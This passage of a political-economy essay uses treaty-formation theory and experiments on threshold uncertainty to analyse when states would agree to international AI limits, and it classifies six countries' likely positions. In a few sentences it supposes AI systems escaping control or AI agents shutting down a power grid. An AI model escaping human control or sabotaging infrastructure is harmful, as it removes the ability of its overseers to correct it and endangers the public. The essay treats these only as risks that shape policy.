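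For AI, vulnerability is the damage a country expects from the systems a treaty would restrict. Criminals or hostile governments could misuse AI, a system could cause an accident or escape control, or a rival state could use AI to gain a military or economic advantage. The abatement cost is the revenue the country's AI companies would lose, the growth the rest of its economy would miss, and any military advantage it would give up.

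Both quantities are harder to measure for AI than they were for sulphur or CFCs, because they depend on what a rival gains. Engineers could price the equipment to clean a Danish power station, and it cost the same whether or not Poland installed any. What a state loses by giving up a military AI system depends on what its rival keeps. If both sides give it up, neither may lose much, but if one cheats, the other could be in serious danger. That risk has no market price, and governments keep many of the relevant facts secret.

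The harm may also be intentional. CFC producers did not want to damage the ozone layer, but a state may develop AI to gain an advantage over another state. Evidence that AI is powerful therefore increases both the damage a state fears from its rival and the advantage it would lose by giving up its own systems.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose two rivals consider a treaty that would limit both. Each puts the probability of serious misuse or accidents at 0.5 and thinks the treaty would then spare it damage worth 2% of national income, so q × D is 1%. The limits would cost each 0.4% in lost revenue. Without a treaty, one of them will win a lasting lead, which is worth 3% of national income to the winner and costs the loser 3%. A state with a 70% chance of winning expects to gain 0.7 × 3% − 0.3 × 3% = 1.2% from the race, which it gives up if it signs.

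| | Chance of winning | Expected value of the race | Harm avoided by signing | Lost revenue | Net gain from signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two evenly matched states | 50% | 0 | 1% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Leader | 70% | 1.2% | 1% | 0.4% | −0.6% |
| Follower | 30% | −1.2% | 1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Two evenly matched states both sign. Once they learn that one of them is ahead, the leader refuses, although its estimate of the danger has not changed. It would sign only if it put the probability of harm above 0.8. If the lead were worth 6% instead of 3%, the leader would lose 2.8% in all by signing, which is more than the full 2% damage, so it would refuse even if it were certain of the harm.

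In principle, the follower could pay the leader to give up its lead. If their economies were the same size, a transfer of 1% of national income would leave both states better off than without a treaty. However, it is hard to imagine a government paying a military rival to do this.

Fear of cheating can prevent agreement even between evenly matched states. If each sees a 25% chance that the other will cheat undetected and take the lead, signing adds an expected loss of 0.25 × 3% = 0.75% for each, and both refuse. Inspections that cut the chance to 5% would make both willing again.

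### Not knowing who will win

The political scientist Oran Young had argued that this kind of uncertainty can help governments agree. In *The politics of international regime formation*, Young (1989) asked why governments create regimes for some cross-border problems but not for others that look similar. He answered with a model he called institutional bargaining. Levy and colleagues, including Young, describe it as an effort to reach consensus when the parties have imperfect information about what they could gain.

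In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), Young distinguishes the resulting "veil of uncertainty" from the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance. People behind Rawls's imaginary veil do not know their place in society, whereas governments know theirs well enough but find it hard to predict how a particular set of rules will affect their interests over time. The idea comes from Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who reasoned that people in this position tend to choose rules they could accept whether they won or lost.

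Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, points out that neither Young nor Brennan and Buchanan put this argument into a formal model. He also cites evidence against it from Richard Cooper's history of treaties on infectious disease, which found that governments cooperated only once they had largely resolved their uncertainty. The two claims are compatible, because the governments Cooper studied disagreed about which measures would work for anyone, while Young's argument concerns governments that do not know which of them will benefit most.

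In Kolstad's own model, identical countries each decide whether to pollute. Cleaning up costs a country 1 unit, and each polluter does γ units of damage to every country, where γ is less than 1. No country cleans up alone, because it would pay 1 to save itself only γ. Members of a treaty decide together, and n members clean up if n × γ is greater than 1.

The stable treaty is the smallest one that meets this condition. With γ at 0.3, it has 4 members, because 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 is above 1 and 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 is not. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop cleaning up, and the country that left is worse off. A fifth member could leave and still benefit from the other four's cleanup. With γ at 0.07, the stable treaty has 15 members. Treaties are therefore larger when each country has less at stake.

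Suppose 20 countries think these two values equally likely. If they learn the true value before joining, the treaty will have 4 or 15 members, an average of 9.5. If they never learn it, they act on the mean value of 0.185, and the treaty has 6 members. If they join first and learn the value before deciding whether to clean up, only a treaty of 4 is stable. A treaty of 6 is no longer stable, because one member could leave and the other five would still clean up if damage proved high.

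In this example, uncertainty reduces membership and the prospect of learning reduces it further. Kolstad finds that learning can also make a second, larger treaty stable if high damage is unlikely enough. His results are the same when countries differ and learn only later how much damage each will suffer, so the model supports Young's argument only under some conditions.

Young's argument has more support under a different measure of success. In *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, Kolstad (2005) measured the difficulty of reaching agreement by the side payments needed to leave no country worse off, and found that uncertainty makes agreement easier. The two rivals above fit this result, since neither needs a payment while they are evenly matched, but the leader needs at least 0.6% of national income once both know it is ahead. In *The role of uncertainty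 and learning for the success of international climate agreements*, Finus and Pintassilgo (2013) argue that learning harms cooperation only in exceptional conditions and that a well-designed agreement can offset the harm.

The number of countries in a treaty matters less for AI than in Kolstad's model, because an agreement between just the United States and China would cover most of the computing power.

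### Not knowing where the danger begins

Uncertainty about the danger itself has a much clearer effect in experiments. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought too few, everyone lost a larger sum. Before buying, students proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

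| Chips needed | Loss for each student if the group fell short | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Groups did no worse when they didn't know the size of the loss, but they did far worse when they didn't know how many chips they needed. When a group needs exactly 150 chips and the others have bought their share, a student who buys less than their own share saves at most €6 and loses €15. When the number may be anything from 100 to 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 return, the buyer gets €0.20 for a chip that costs €1, although it is worth €2 to the group. Groups that didn't know the number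 proposed higher targets than the others, about 166 chips on average, and then bought roughly half that many.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how precisely the threshold has to be known. By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth buying only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 16 chips. When the range was 145 to 155, four of ten groups bought enough chips to be certain of avoiding the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When the range was 140 to 160, no group was certain to avoid it. The share of students who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged was 80% with the narrower range and 55% with the wider one. The study reports 500 students, but 200 of them seem to be the same people as in the 2012 study, because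 the results for the known threshold and the widest range match.

A warning may also come too late to help. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played a game in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and would lose 90% of what they had left if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Groups that knew from the start that the threshold was $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss. Groups told only that it lay between $0 and $240 had a 42% chance. Learning halfway through that it lay between $84 and $156 did not help. Groups that learned halfway through that it lay between $108 and $132 contributed more afterward and had a 61% chance of avoiding the loss, but with ten groups in each condition, the improvement on 42% could be luck.

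For AI, the threshold might be the amount of training computation above which a model could escape control. Researchers have proposed starting regulation at amounts that differ by a factor of 10,000. An assessment that narrowed this range to a factor of ten would be a scientific advance, but it might leave governments' incentives almost unchanged.

Students playing for €15 are a poor substitute for governments, and none of them began with a lead to protect. Their behaviour mostly supports the interest-based explanation, because information influenced players by changing what they stood to gain. But self-interest alone predicts that nobody will buy chips when the threshold is very uncertain, and groups facing that uncertainty still bought almost 80 chips.

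Evidence can therefore help or hinder a treaty, depending on what it shows. States agree more easily when they know exactly where a shared danger begins, but a state that learns it would probably win without a treaty has a reason to refuse one. A single assessment could contain both kinds of evidence.

### Six states and their positions

States can be roughly classified using the UN panel's figures for the largest known AI clusters, which place about 75% of the computing power in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else. The share of this computing power outside a country's control is a simple indicator of its vulnerability, because a treaty protects a country mainly against foreign systems. A share above half counts as high. For sulphur, the equivalent indicator was imported pollution, which predicted ratification better than environmental damage did.

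The cost indicator is a country's share of the computing power divided by its share of world economic output. The United States produces about a quarter of world output and China about a sixth. A score above 1 counts as high because limits on computing would then burden that economy more than the average one. All other countries together score about 0.17, and the four of them in the table are assumed to score well below 1.

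| State | Computing power outside its control | Cost score | Predicted type | Recorded position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 3 | Dragger | Refused the 2025 Paris statement; voted against the UN panel |
| China | 85% | 0.9 | Pusher, narrowly | Signed at Bletchley and Paris but not in Seoul; voted for the panel |
| France | At least 90% | Low | Pusher | Hosted the 2025 summit; signed the Paris Call |
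| United Kingdom | At least 90% | Low | Pusher | Hosted the Bletchley summit; refused the 2025 Paris statement |
| India | At least 90% | Low | Pusher | Hosted the 2026 summit, which produced a voluntary declaration |
| Paraguay | At least 90% | Low | Pusher | Voted against the UN panel |

The United States behaves as predicted, and so does France in its recent diplomacy. But in late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in arguing for self-regulation of the general-purpose models covered by the EU's AI Act. That position suits a country with a promising developer, Mistral, to protect. Britain objected, as a pusher might, that the Paris statement did too little on national security. India fits the prediction less well. Developing countries have generally asked for help to build AI before rules to restrain it, and if limits would deny India future growth, it has more to lose than its present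 computing power suggests.

These indicators clearly fail to explain Paraguay's vote, since it had almost nothing to lose from the panel but joined the United States in voting against it. It may have done so out of loyalty or in the hope of something in return, neither of which the indicators measure. Paraguay is also unusual among small states, since nearly all the countries that voted supported the panel.

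China's classification depends on the count of known clusters being fairly complete. If uncounted clusters brought its share to 20%, its cost score would rise from 0.9 to 1.2, and it would become an intermediate. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta would then expect it to be less enthusiastic about strict rules, even though the danger had not changed. The United States would also become an intermediate if its officials thought a Chinese lead was the main danger.

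Both indicators come from the same data, so a country with a lot of computing power will usually have a high cost score and low exposure to foreign systems. This comes close to dividing the United States from everyone else. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta suggested pooling scores from many environmental problems to set the lines between high and low. That would make the lines less arbitrary, but it requires a common unit, and nobody has one that covers a lost military lead.

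Haas would compare the same states by how much access their experts have to government. Britain should support an agreement most firmly, since AI safety researchers hold senior government posts there, and American support should have weakened as experts lost influence. Both predictions are roughly right, although neither Britain's refusal in Paris nor the American change of policy followed a loss of experts. Little is publicly known about who advises the governments of China, India and Paraguay on this subject. Levy and colleagues warned in 1995 that arguments about epistemic communities needed much more development before anyone could test them properly, and this comparison has the same problem.

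Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of either explanation on AI treaties, or a forecast like the one Sprinz and colleagues made before the Paris climate conference. Most writers have asked what a treaty should contain. Scholefield and colleagues say an agreement would need scientific consensus, standards, audits, verification and incentives, among other things. Consensus is central to Haas's account and incentives are central to Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's, but the list does not show which of the two would move a reluctant government.

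Righetti's tests for persuading policymakers are closer to a prediction. Scholefield and colleagues report his view that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because a model that can answer biology questions may still not help a novice make a weapon. His approach assumes that governments hold back because they doubt the danger. That may be true of Britain or France, but it is only part of the American objection.

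### Five kinds of evidence

The UN panel's first comprehensive report, due in 2027, will be an example of a consensus report. On Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's interest-based explanation, it should make little difference to the United States unless it changes American estimates of damage or cost. If the United States accepted an expensive duty after the report with those estimates unchanged, that would count against their explanation. France and Britain could ask for stricter rules at little expense. A report that traced harm from one country to another would have more effect than one that described only the harm's extent or causes. Haas would expect the earliest changes where the panel's members and their colleagues advise ministers, so it would count against his explanation if governments with no such advisers moved first.

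**A government's own finding about its infrastructure.** A discovery that AI agents could shut down the national power grid would show a government the damage its own country faces. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's reasoning suggests that the government would first repair what it could at home, as the United States did in 2026, and then seek a treaty only against the danger that remained. India or France might seek a treaty sooner, because they control so few of the leading systems. Haas would expect the officials who made the discovery to gain influence at home, but he would not expect other governments to follow if those officials kept it secret. The interest-based explanation would have difficulty accounting for a state that could solve the problem alone but still asked for costly international limits. Haas's network would look unnecessary if governments drew the same conclusion from similar findings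 without any contact between their experts.

**A serious incident abroad**

After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of April 1986, governments took about five months to agree on two conventions, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. Young mentions that Hans Blix, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, helped promote them. Neither convention limited reactors, and an interest-based account such as Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's would predict rapid agreement on such undemanding duties. For stricter rules, it predicts that the countries most exposed to a repeat will move first. Finland, for instance, has been willing to pay to control pollution in neighbouring Russian regions because it damages Finland's own environment. Strict demands from states with no exposure would weaken this account. Haas expects governments to ask experts what the incident means, so their positions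 should follow the experts' interpretation. His account would be weaker if governments agreed on limits before consulting any experts.

**Cheaper safeguards or verification** would be the best test of the five, because they would change the cost of limits without any new evidence of danger. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's interest-based explanation predicts that the United States would move, and that China would too if its costs are high. Haas predicts little movement unless experts also gain influence. If reliable inspections became cheap and the United States still refused every limit, that would count heavily against Sprinz and Vaahtoranta. If it accepted limits while the same officials and advisers remained in place, that would count heavily against Haas.

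According to Scholefield and colleagues, researchers favour limits on computation partly because inspectors could detect and count the hardware, which comes from a concentrated supply chain. But better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a given model, and Heim and Koessler, whom they cite, think regulators may have to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. Inspection could therefore become harder even as inspection tools improve.

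**Proof of large strategic gains.** If AI can break a rival's encryption or decide a war, the leading state has more to lose from a treaty. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's interest-based explanation predicts that the United States would resist limits more strongly, while China would press for them or, if it thought it could catch up, race harder. On Haas's account, the response would depend on who interprets the proof for ministers. Safety researchers might persuade them that nobody should have such power, while military advisers might persuade them to obtain it first. If the United States offered strict limits soon after its officials learned how large their lead was, that would count against the interest-based explanation. Evidence against Haas would be a government abandoning limits while the same safety experts remained in office and agreed with one another.

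The cryptography findings of December 2026 may be both a warning and proof of this kind, because the American government learned of them first. If Washington is less willing to discuss joint guardrails in 2027 than Trump was in November, even though its officials now think the danger is greater, the more likely reason is the value of that lead.
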